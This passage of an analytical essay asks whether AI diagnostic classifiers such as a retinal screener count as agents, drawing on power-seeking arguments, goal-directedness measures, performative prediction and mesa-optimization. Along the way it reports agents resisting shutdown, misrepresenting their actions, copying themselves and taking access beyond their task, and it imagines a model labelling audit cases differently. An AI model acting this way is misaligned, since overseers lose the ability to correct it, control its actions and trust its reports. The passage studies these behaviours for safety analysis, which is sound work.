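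Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the idea precise by asking what an agent would do if its preferences were random. Suppose it can choose between a path that leads to one fixed outcome and a path that lets it pick between two others. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so it should take the path with the choice two times out of three. If that path left nine outcomes open, it should take it nine times out of ten. When the fixed outcome is being switched off, most possible agents of this kind would rather keep running.

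The argument that this makes AI dangerous needs several more steps. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out a leading version by Joe Carlsmith, who claims that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the goals people want than to build misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
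4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with most goals, agents with unwanted goals will tend to seek it, and it will be hard to find a useful goal for which power has no value. Tarsney adds that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so developers can't assume that a very capable agent will be benign. Before releasing it, they would have to be confident that training had removed any tendency to seek power.

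Thorstad argues that discussions of instrumental convergence conflate the claim that power would help an agent with the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. The argument from instrumental convergence also depends on an even stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Misalignment alone doesn't imply this, since an agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous.

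Defenders of the argument point to cases where training went wrong. One agent's developers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to open chests. Thorstad replies that many such cases involve very simple systems and that modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give every living human tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

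His distinction between helping and pursuing is sound, but the conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence. It shows that the model can identify the right answer when asked directly. An agent in the middle of a long task may face a similar choice when nobody is asking and nothing in its instructions marks it as a moral one.

Experiments on agents give the other side more support. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) reports that in tests by the AI company Anthropic and the research groups Palisade Research and Apollo Research, some agents resisted deactivation, misrepresented what they were doing and sometimes tried to copy themselves to other machines. Chin attributes this to the pursuit of goals by systems with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. The researchers set up adversarial conditions, so the tests show that agents can behave this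 way but give little evidence of how often they would in ordinary use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident illustrates how agents with a limited task can take access that nobody meant them to have.

None of this establishes the catastrophic version that Thorstad attacks. Tarsney takes a middle position, that the idea contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. For instance, an agent might have to choose between more money and more information, and the better choice depends on what it wants. He thinks predictions become more reliable for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which are also the agents people have most reason to fear.

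The argument assumes an agent that adjusts its actions to serve a goal. This is why some researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, have proposed building capable AI systems that are not agents. The argument does not apply to a system that runs without supervision but does not adjust its actions in this way, although that system's mistakes can still hurt people.

### When researchers merge the terms

Like Mitchell and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel blur agency and autonomy. They treat autonomy as only one of four parts of agency, but when discussing autonomy they write that "agency is best understood" as the capacity to act without external direction, apparently meaning autonomy.

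In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) say they use "agent" and "autonomy" almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only part of agency that their experiments vary, though they don't consider the words synonymous. In five online studies, participants from the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts and people lose money. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how far each party caused the outcome, was to blame for it and could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without that party.

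In the first study, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI decides to do it by hacking. The 50 participants rated how much each had caused the loss, giving the AI an average of 80 and the user 42. The second study, with about 160 people, varied who chose the goal and the means.

| AI agency | Who chooses | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The user chooses the goal and the means | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
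| Medium | The user chooses the goal, the AI the means | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| High | The AI chooses both | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

Participants in this study shifted responsibility to the AI once it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to how far they thought it had caused the loss, even though the AI in that version set out to gain influence over society.

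In the third study, the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and the human came up with the idea of hacking, participants rated the human above 90 for causing the loss and the AI below 30. When the AI ordered the hacking, they still held the human more responsible, although in the original version, with the roles reversed, they had blamed the human who gave that order. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to refuse than an AI.

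In the fourth study, the story also included the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored its safety test results or failed to run the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. The fifth study divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, participants rated the tool 78 as a cause of the loss, the language model 69 and the user 25.

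All five studies use the same crime, and ratings of a story may not match a jury's decision in a real case. Carro and Lagnado's "autonomy" is closer to Chan and colleagues' "underspecification", since it concerns how much of the goal and the method people leave to the AI. None of the studies isolates the effect of having a person check the AI's work before it is used, which is what matters when a clinic uses a retinal program without an ophthalmologist.

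## Does removing the human reader make a classifier an agent?

A retinal program with a threshold of 0.50 might give a score of 0.38 to the photographs of a patient with retinopathy and return a negative result. In a clinic where an ophthalmologist confirms every result, the ophthalmologist may notice a haemorrhage and refer her anyway, whereas staff at a clinic with no human reader tell her to come back in 12 months. The program produces the same score and label in both clinics because it runs the same weights on the same photographs, and the ophthalmologist's review is not an input.

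The clinics differ in what happens after the label appears. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, IDx-DR missed 13 of the 100 who had disease. If an ophthalmologist caught 60% of those misses, about five patients would go home undiagnosed, compared with 13 in the clinic without an ophthalmologist. Removing the reader therefore more than doubles the number of undiagnosed patients without changing the program. But an ophthalmologist who approved every result without looking would also let all 13 go home, and the two clinics would be the same in practice. The radiologists in the PRAIM study may have come closer to doing this when they saw the software's "normal" tag.

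### Scoring the devices on four characteristics

The table compares these devices with Operator on the four characteristics of agency that Chan and colleagues list. Operator is OpenAI's language-model agent, which reads web pages and fills in online forms. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) describes it as it was in February 2025. The grades are judgements based on product descriptions, and they assume that neither medical device has a human reader.

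| | IDx-DR | ChestLink | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low. Developers chose the lesions to detect and the possible results | Low. It can report an X-ray as normal or leave it to a radiologist | High. The user names an outcome and the model works out the steps |
| Directness of impact | Medium. No clinician checks the reading, but a doctor and the patient act on it | Medium to high. A normal report is final, and nobody is due to look at the image again | High. Clicks and submitted forms take effect at once, though the user can take over |
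| Goal-directedness | Low to medium. Training made its labels accurate, but it takes no further steps towards any objective | Low to medium, for the same reason | High. It checks interim results and corrects its own mistakes |
| Long-term planning | None. Each patient is a separate calculation | None. Each X-ray is a separate calculation | Medium. It plans across many steps but keeps nothing between sessions |

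If an ophthalmologist confirmed each result, IDx-DR's directness of impact would fall to low, and its other three grades would stay the same. The same is true of ChestLink when a radiologist reads and signs every report.

The grade for goal-directedness is debatable. Developers trained IDx-DR to reduce a measurable error, so any accurate classifier would get a fairly high grade under a literal reading of Chan and colleagues' definition. But the training ended before either clinic bought the program, so a higher grade would apply equally in both.

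This scheme counts directness of impact towards agency, so the retinal program does have slightly more agency in the clinic without a human reader. The difference is small because directness matters most when a system also has a plan that a person could interrupt. Chan and colleagues also quote Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions and learning. A locked retinal program has very little autonomy in that sense, with or without an ophthalmologist.

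Wissuchek and Zschech use a different scale, which grades systems on eight dimensions from 0 (non-agentic) to 3 (a speculative level close to human intelligence). IDx-DR would get 0 for reasoning because it maps each input straight to an output, 0 for context because it treats each patient in isolation, and 0 for self-improvement because its weights never change. Its only point would be for perception, because it processes one kind of input. Operator's grades add up to 14 out of 24. Adding such grades is crude, although Wissuchek and Zschech do it themselves to sort systems into types. None of their dimensions concerns whether a person checks the output, so IDx-DR would get 1 out of 24 in both clinics.

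### What if "refer" sent patients home?

The deployed IDx-DR network fails the adaptation test because it wouldn't change its outputs if their effects changed. Suppose a fault in the clinic's record system swaps the two messages, so that a positive result produces a letter telling the patient to return in 12 months and a negative result produces a referral. With the patients from the program's trial, the clinic would send home 173 of the 198 who had disease and refer 556 of the 621 who didn't. The program would still give the same labels a year later, because nothing in the photographs shows what the clinic does with its results.

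An ophthalmologist confirming the results would probably notice the fault on the first morning and start working around it. Without one, the clinic would have to wait for a complaint, perhaps from an eye specialist who had been sent many healthy people. On this test, removing the human reader removes an agent from the clinic without adding one.

Operator would probably do better in a similar situation. If a website's "submit" button started clearing the form instead of sending it, the next screenshot would show an empty form, and the model could try another way to send it.

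*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) defines agency by three requirements. A system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. IDx-DR arguably meets the first requirement in its most basic form, by reacting to each input. It has no representation of what happens after it outputs "refer", so it has nothing to update when the consequences change.

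The training process needs a separate test. Kenton and colleagues distinguish changes made before a system settles on a policy from changes made afterwards, when it can no longer adapt. The swapped messages came afterwards. Suppose instead that the record system had the fault before anyone trained the program. The training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce its loss, which measures the gap between the network's scores and the experts' labels. The photographs and labels don't record what a clinic later does with a result, so the algorithm would produce the same network.

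The outcome would change only if the developers knew about the fault. They could then reverse the labels, and the same algorithm would produce a network that gave high scores to healthy eyes. The algorithm responds only to its loss, so any response to what happens to patients has to come from the developers. In the reinforcement learning that Kenton and colleagues discuss, rewards come from the environment, so training can respond to a change in an action's effects without anyone reporting it. A retinal program trained on a fixed set of labelled photographs gets no such feedback.

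With respect to patients' health, then, the agent is the company together with its training process. Before release, the company set the goal that the screener serves by deciding, for example, which disease to look for, whose labels to trust and which errors to penalise. Regulators can examine those decisions, which stay the same if a clinic later stops employing an ophthalmologist.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learning algorithm does this when it searches for weights that give a network low error. The paper uses image classifiers as an example of networks that are produced by such a search but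 do not, in general, perform one themselves.

The qualifier "in general" is needed because the paper also argues that training could produce a network that runs its own search. This seems unlikely in a retinal screener, which has only two possible disease results to search through and doesn't need a plan to recognise a haemorrhage. But calling the network a classifier doesn't prove that it runs no search, and being certain would require examining its internal workings.

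### Comparing a goal with a threshold

Orseau and colleagues' comparison between a goal and a mechanical rule can be tried on a small scale with the ten patients from the start. With a threshold of 0.50, the program was right about eight of them and wrong about two.

One explanation is that the program is trying to get diseased patients referred and healthy ones sent home, but makes mistakes. If every error rate ε from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the probability of this exact record is

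G = ∫ (1 − ε)⁸ ε² dε = 1/495

The mechanical explanation is that the program flags anyone whose score reaches a threshold. Suppose an observer knows the scores but not the threshold, and considers the 19 values 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.95 equally likely. Only 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60 reproduce all ten results, so the probability of those results under the mechanical explanation is D = 3/19. The odds are 78 to 1 in favour of this explanation, mainly because it predicts the two mistakes, which would have to be lapses under the goal explanation.

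Now suppose the clinic's messages get swapped and ten more patients arrive with the same scores and conditions. The program gives the same labels, so only two of the new patients get the right outcome.

| Record | Probability given the goal | Probability given a threshold | Odds in favour of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patients, normal messages | 1 in 495 | 3 in 19 | 78 to 1 |
| The same ten, plus ten with swapped messages | 1 in 3,879,876 | 3 in 19 | About 610,000 to 1 |

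The calculation favours the mechanical explanation because it takes the scores as given. For an observer who had only the photographs, "it is looking for retinopathy" would be a far shorter description than the full list of weights, as with AlphaGo's network. But the rules of Go define a win, while the short description of a retinal program works only if experts have already established which patients have retinopathy. The description of the weights also has a fixed length, however long, while the goal explanation gets worse as wrong outcomes accumulate. With enough patients, the mechanical explanation would still be the better one.

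One could keep the goal explanation by changing the program's goal to giving the correct label, whatever happens to the patient. The program does this as well after the swap as before. But this goal concerns only the program's own output, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the choice of goals is flexible enough.

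The same paper proposes a numerical measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It is the improvement in predicting a system's choices that comes from assuming the system pursues a particular goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, compared with assuming it chooses at random. For a simple yes-or-no choice that serves the goal in a share a of cases,

MEG = ln 2 + a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

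A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time has a MEG of 0.19, and one that always does has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. IDx-DR correctly classified 729 of the 819 patients in its trial, or 89%. If we treat the patient's true condition like the location of the cheese, IDx-DR's MEG for correct referrals is about 0.35.

MEG complicates the claim that removing the reader changes only the directness of impact. A system's MEG is always zero for an outcome it can't affect. If the ophthalmologist ignored the program entirely, the program's MEG for correct referrals would be zero. If the ophthalmologist then left, its MEG would be 0.35, even though its weights hadn't changed.

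However, an ophthalmologist who *confirms* results doesn't ignore them. Suppose this doctor corrects 60% of the program's errors of either kind and never overturns a correct result. A correct label then always leads to the right outcome, and a wrong label does so 60% of the time. The label still affects the outcome, but less than before. MEG doesn't depend on the size of that effect, so it is 0.35 again, and would be even if the doctor corrected 99% of the errors. Removing a reader who was using the program's results therefore doesn't change the program's MEG.

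One weakness of MEG is that it gives the same value to a system that reliably defeats a goal as to one that reliably achieves it, so IDx-DR would get 0.35 even with its messages swapped. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions giving harmful performance a negative sign, and suggests that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from accidental ones. The adaptation test is more informative than MEG for a device whose effects can change while its outputs stay the same.

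### The case for calling the screener an agent

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, agency comes in degrees, and goals and beliefs still lack a precise mathematical definition. Without a sharp boundary between agents and other systems, it is hard to say why a system that finds sick people and gets them to a doctor should have no agency at all.

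Philosophers often discuss this problem using a thermostat. Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "start heating if the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues go further, arguing that any system with outputs can be described as having a goal. By their argument, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

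Abel and colleagues argue that whether such a goal is meaningful depends on a frame of reference that the observer brings. Where the system ends, whether it is the source of its own actions, and what counts as adapting also depend on the frame. A retinal program gives different photographs different labels, which counts as adapting in one frame, but it always gives the same photograph the same label, so in another frame it doesn't adapt. They present this as a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

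Several other papers deny that a thermostat is an agent. Miehling and colleagues exclude it because it can't adapt. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says the thermostat merely reacts, and most people wouldn't want to call it a true agent. This appeal to common opinion is weak, since Abel and colleagues could reply that most people share a frame. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the thermostat a "delegated system" instead of a "delegated agent" because it only compares the temperature with a setting, but gives it partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching.

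IDx-DR has even less feedback than a thermostat, because after it flags one patient, the next photographs come from someone else. In both clinics, the closest thing it has to feedback is its image-quality check, which can reject a photograph and lead the operator to take another.

Abel and colleagues' argument also doesn't show that removing the reader matters. An observer who picks a frame has to use it for both clinics. If the program counts as an agent under that frame when nobody checks its results, it also counts as one when an ophthalmologist checks them. If the observer instead treats the whole clinic as the system, removing the ophthalmologist takes away the part that could pursue the patients' health most flexibly.

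A better argument for the screener's agency starts from its operating point, which does encode values. Suppose the score is the probability p that a patient has the disease. Let C_FN be the cost of a miss (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of a false alarm (a false positive). Clearing the patient has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and referring them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Referral is the cheaper choice when

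(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the best threshold. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.50. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. With that threshold, a patient with an 8% chance of disease should get a referral, because the expected harm is equivalent to 1.52 false alarms if they are cleared and 0.92 if they are referred.

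For the ten patients, the thresholds of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 each produce two errors, so they are equally good if all errors count the same. If a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, the totals are 2, 20 and 38. An observer who saw only a program's results could estimate how much more heavily it weights a miss than a false alarm. This argument is persuasive because people often infer one another's values in much the same way.

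But the developers chose those costs, and the program doesn't look for ways to lower them. Removing the reader makes the difference visible. Suppose the ophthalmologist rereads only the negative results and catches 60% of the misses. A miss by the program then costs an average of 0.4 × 19 = 7.6 false alarms, and the best threshold is 1/8.6, or about 0.12. When the ophthalmologist leaves, the best threshold falls to 0.05. A system that was trying to minimise the cost, and knew about the change, would lower its threshold. The retinal program stays at 0.12 until someone at the company changes it. In the meantime, patients with a 5% to 12% chance of disease go home when a referral would be the better choice. (Vara's ATMON, which sets the operating point at each site, makes that product a less clear case.)

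A system that sought lower costs would also have reason to consider actions other than adjusting the threshold. Many correctly referred patients never see a specialist, so reminding them of their appointments might prevent more blindness than better image reading. Given access to a telephone, such a system might start calling patients, while IDx-DR would still return one of its three messages.

### Harm without agency

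A program that isn't an agent can still do a lot of harm. If IDx-DR screened a million people and 100,000 had the disease, it would miss about 12,600 of them at its trial sensitivity. Doctors miss patients too, but their mistakes tend to differ from one doctor to the next. The program repeats its mistakes at every clinic that uses it, so a patient who sought a second opinion at another of these clinics could well get the same wrong answer. If the swapped messages came from a fault in the manufacturer's software rather than in one clinic's records, the program could send home about 87,000 of the 100,000 people with disease.

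Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, but they don't suggest that only agents are dangerous. They cite research on automated decision-making, in which algorithms make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention, in areas such as health care, courts and public services. These systems can cause widespread, long-term harms similar to those that Chan and colleagues expect from more agentic ones.

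The right precautions are different, however. A retinal screener has no plan that a correction would disrupt, so its manufacturer doesn't need to worry that it will hide its errors or resist an update. The manufacturer still needs a way to find out about errors, because a clinic without an ophthalmologist may not discover a missed case until the patient's sight gets worse.

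## Could a diagnostic classifier become an agent later?

IDx-DR's weights stay fixed until its manufacturer changes them, so the program that clinics use today can't become an agent by itself. But a company that hears about missed cases will want to retrain its program, using data that depend partly on the results the program gave doctors earlier. It may also replace the image network with a more general model. Either change could in principle produce a system that selects its outputs for their effects, under conditions that today's retinal screeners mostly don't meet.

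### When predictions change the data

Machine learning usually assumes that a model doesn't influence the data it will be used on. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) dropped this assumption. It calls a prediction performative if acting on the prediction affects the outcome being predicted. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

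Let θ stand for the model's weights, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and ℓ for the loss. The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Companies usually respond to shifting data by retraining on recent cases. If retraining on the data that a model brings about gives back the same model, the model is "performatively stable". Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

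ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the weights change, γ how strongly the loss curves around its minimum, and β how abruptly its slope can change. If the data shift too much in response to the model, retraining may never settle. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each new model is trained on the outcomes that followed the last one's predictions, so it makes the opposite mistake.

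Another of their examples, adapted here to medicine, does converge. Suppose the chance of dying within a year is 70% for patients with a certain sign and 30% for patients without it. Doctors who see a program's predictions treat patients less actively when the predicted risk is high and more actively when it is low. This pushes the real risk further from 50%, by a fifth of the gap between the prediction and 50%. The table shows the patients with the sign.

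| Version | Predicted risk | Share who die once doctors use it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% |
| Second | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable | 75% | 75% |
| Lowest performative risk | 83.3% | 76.7% |

The model in the last row is wrong about the risk by more than six points, yet its average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188). This is because more extreme predictions change the outcomes in a way that makes deaths easier to predict. Ordinary retraining fits each batch of data as given, so it doesn't search for this model. A procedure that directly minimized performative risk would find it, even though more patients with the sign would die.

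Retraining can also settle on a stable model that performs badly, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which that model has the highest performative risk possible. The convergence proof also requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum, which neural networks generally lack. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore restates the theory so that the data depend on a network's predictions rather than its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining on data from several earlier versions of a model converges in more situations than retraining on data from only the latest version.

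These effects are strongest for prognosis, where the outcome comes after the prediction. A retinal screener reports existing disease, so its result can't change the photograph it has just analysed, only next year's, if the patient is referred and treated.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. Because the side effects are unpleasant, the centre decides to treat only those likely to live longest. It uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them a lower chance of survival and the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

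Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. The last column gives the AUC, a common measure of accuracy. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

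The new policy causes 20 deaths within six months, and the model's accuracy goes up. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would count the policy as a success.

It might instead check calibration, meaning whether 40% of patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. Here only 20% do, so the model would fail. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it made no difference to outcomes, so a helpful model would fail too. After retraining, the model would pass because it would correctly predict 20%. It would then be performatively stable but still harmful, because the centre would go on withholding a treatment that works.

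A useful model can also appear to get worse. If a hospital that treated nobody begins to treat high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients do better than the model predicted, so its AUC falls and the hospital might withdraw it. According to the paper, the best safeguard is a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

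The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. But the paper's simulations produced harmful self-fulfilling prophecies without extreme treatment effects. The model was a fixed function with no goal, and the harm came from the hospital's rule for using it to decide whom to treat.

### Missed cases and the next training set

A negative result from a retinal screener can also be self-fulfilling, at least in the medical records. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, IDx-DR refers 182, of whom 87 have more than mild retinopathy. It clears 818, of whom 13 have it. If every referred patient sees a specialist, the company can learn which of the 182 referrals were correct. Nobody examines the other 818, so the records show only the 87 cases the program found, and its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

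Suppose the company retrains the program on these records. If it uses only the patients with a confirmed diagnosis, 48% of the training set has the disease, compared with 10% of the patients in the clinic, and the set includes none of the cases the program missed. If the company adds the 818 cleared patients and labels them healthy, 13 of those labels are wrong. The program already scored those patients' eyes too low, so training on the wrong labels would push the scores of similar eyes down further. Statisticians call the underlying problem verification bias. An ophthalmologist who read every photograph would label all 1,000 patients and catch some of the 13 missed cases.

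Autonomous triage leaves the same gap. Without radiologists, the 45 cancers in PRAIM's "normal" group would have been archived as healthy, and Vara could have corrected the labels only for those found later.

Having specialists grade a random sample of 500 cleared retinal photographs would help. They could expect to find up to eight missed cases, although some disease might not be visible in the photographs. The audit would reveal a serious decline in accuracy over time but provide few examples for training. The company would also need permission to link its results to later eye examinations.

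### Training that rewards changing the inputs

So far the program has influenced its data but gained nothing from doing so. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that could improve their scores by making their own task easier. It calls any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs "auto-induced distributional shift". Such a change may be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. An incentive to cause the shift is "present" if the shift would raise the learner's score. That incentive is "revealed" if the training procedure would lead a capable learner to cause the shift, and "hidden" otherwise.

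In their simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, it loses some accuracy now, but the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict.

Learners that used ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the current error, almost never did this. The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, even though the measure of performance stayed the same. This method runs several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that happened to guess high had an easier task afterwards, so it scored well and was copied. Failures were more common with large populations and frequent replacement.

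Removing the outer selection step doesn't always stop a learner from pursuing later rewards. In a second test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and was meant to maximize only its immediate reward. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had no outer selection step but still gave up immediate reward for later benefit in three of five runs.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Population-based training made it accurate sooner, but its users' interests drifted faster and further. Moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own changes, nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests but did not work well for the news recommender. The experiments show that the way a company selects new versions matters, even if every version is an ordinary predictor. They don't show how often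 real products behave this way, because the researchers built the possibility of a shift into all these environments.

Training on a fixed archive cannot reward a retinal program for changing its inputs. But a company could release three versions, with thresholds of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75, and keep the one with the fewest reported errors. Among the ten patients introduced at the start, the versions would produce two, one and zero false alarms, which specialists would discover because they examine everyone who is referred. The versions would miss zero, one and two patients with disease, and nobody would discover those errors. The company would therefore keep the third version, even though it misses half the patients with disease.

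The selection process would have favoured errors that go unnoticed, without that program learning to hide them. The same could happen with weights if the company repeated the process over many rounds of retraining. Under the adaptation test, the agent would again be the process that produced the program.

### What FDA lets a company retrain

American rules make a process like this hard to run without telling the regulator. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can get future changes approved in advance. The manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). Other modifications can still require a new application.

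Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended modifications, explain how the company will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. A retinal screener's plan might allow retraining on photographs from a new camera. It could require the new version to reach a set sensitivity on expert-graded photographs, and explain what the company would do if that version fell short. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA's guidance documents are not legally enforceable in themselves.

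This kind of plan is a good defence against uncontrolled retraining. A company choosing among live versions would have to describe its selection method, and a reviewer could ask how that method counts missed cases. The plans may protect less against self-fulfilling prophecies. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised FDA's earlier principles for such plans because the monitoring seemed to centre on predictive performance, a check the radiotherapy model would pass even while patients died.

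### Goals that nobody specified

Training might also produce a network that runs its own search, guided by an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* calls such a network a "mesa-optimizer". Training could favour one when a task is too varied for a list of fixed responses, because a general search procedure can handle many situations.

The network's internal objective only has to match the developers' objective on the training data, so the network could do well in every test and then pursue something else in a new situation. The paper calls the task of making the two objectives match "inner alignment", and adds that safety properties of the training algorithm may not carry over to the network.

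This was mostly a theoretical argument when the paper appeared in 2019. Some of the clearest evidence since then comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. They found that the network represents moves from later in the best line of play, and that these representations affect its choice of the next move. So a frozen network that takes in a position and outputs a move can do some planning internally. The finding doesn't show that the network has an objective other than winning.

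Evidence about language models is more worrying but harder to interpret. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of models that deceived, resisted shutdown, or adjusted their behaviour when they detected a test. Internal search in pursuit of a hidden objective could explain all of this, but so could imitation, since the models learned from text by people who deceive one another and want to survive. The difference may not matter much for safety if the behaviour is the same.

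Looking ahead helps in chess because the value of a move depends on what follows, but it would be of little use to a retinal network because a haemorrhage is already in the photograph. IDx-DR's lesion detectors learned from small patches of retinal images, which contain no examples of people pursuing goals. The program also keeps no memory from one patient to the next, so it couldn't carry out a plan that took more than one result.

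If a clinic used a general-purpose language model to read the images, the model could also be given information about what happens after it labels a patient, which IDx-DR has no way to receive. Suppose someone tells the model that the record system has swapped the two messages, so that "refer" now sends patients home. The model might answer "negative" for a patient with obvious disease so that she gets an appointment. That would help her, but the model would have chosen the label for its effect. If it read that the eye clinic had a three-month queue, it might start clearing borderline patients. If it could also tell which cases were part of an audit, the audit would be less informative, because the model could label those cases differently.

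The retinal screeners on the market don't work this way. Programs that draft chest X-ray reports for radiologists to review come closest. Writing a report doesn't make a model an agent either, but such a model can respond to far more of its situation than a retinal network can.

### The debate over tool AI

Whether companies keep building narrow classifiers depends partly on what works best. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and displays it but doesn't drive the car. Such a tool could calculate which action would best serve some purpose and explain its reasoning, and a person would decide what to do.

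The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outperform tools. A tool has to wait for a person, who is slow and expensive, so a competitor who removes the person gains an advantage. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to collect and which calculations to run can learn more from the same resources.

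In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler instead expected general capability to come from a large collection of AI services, each doing a limited task. Some of these services would develop new ones. Together they could do almost anything a single superintelligent agent could do, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

Medical screening weakens the first part of Gwern's argument, because IDx-DR removed the slow and expensive human reader and is still a fixed function. A company can therefore save that cost without building an agent. His second point is stronger here, since a system that chose its own tests could well diagnose more accurately than one limited to four photographs. But a narrow intended use limits the incentive to build such a system, because each extension of that use requires new evidence.

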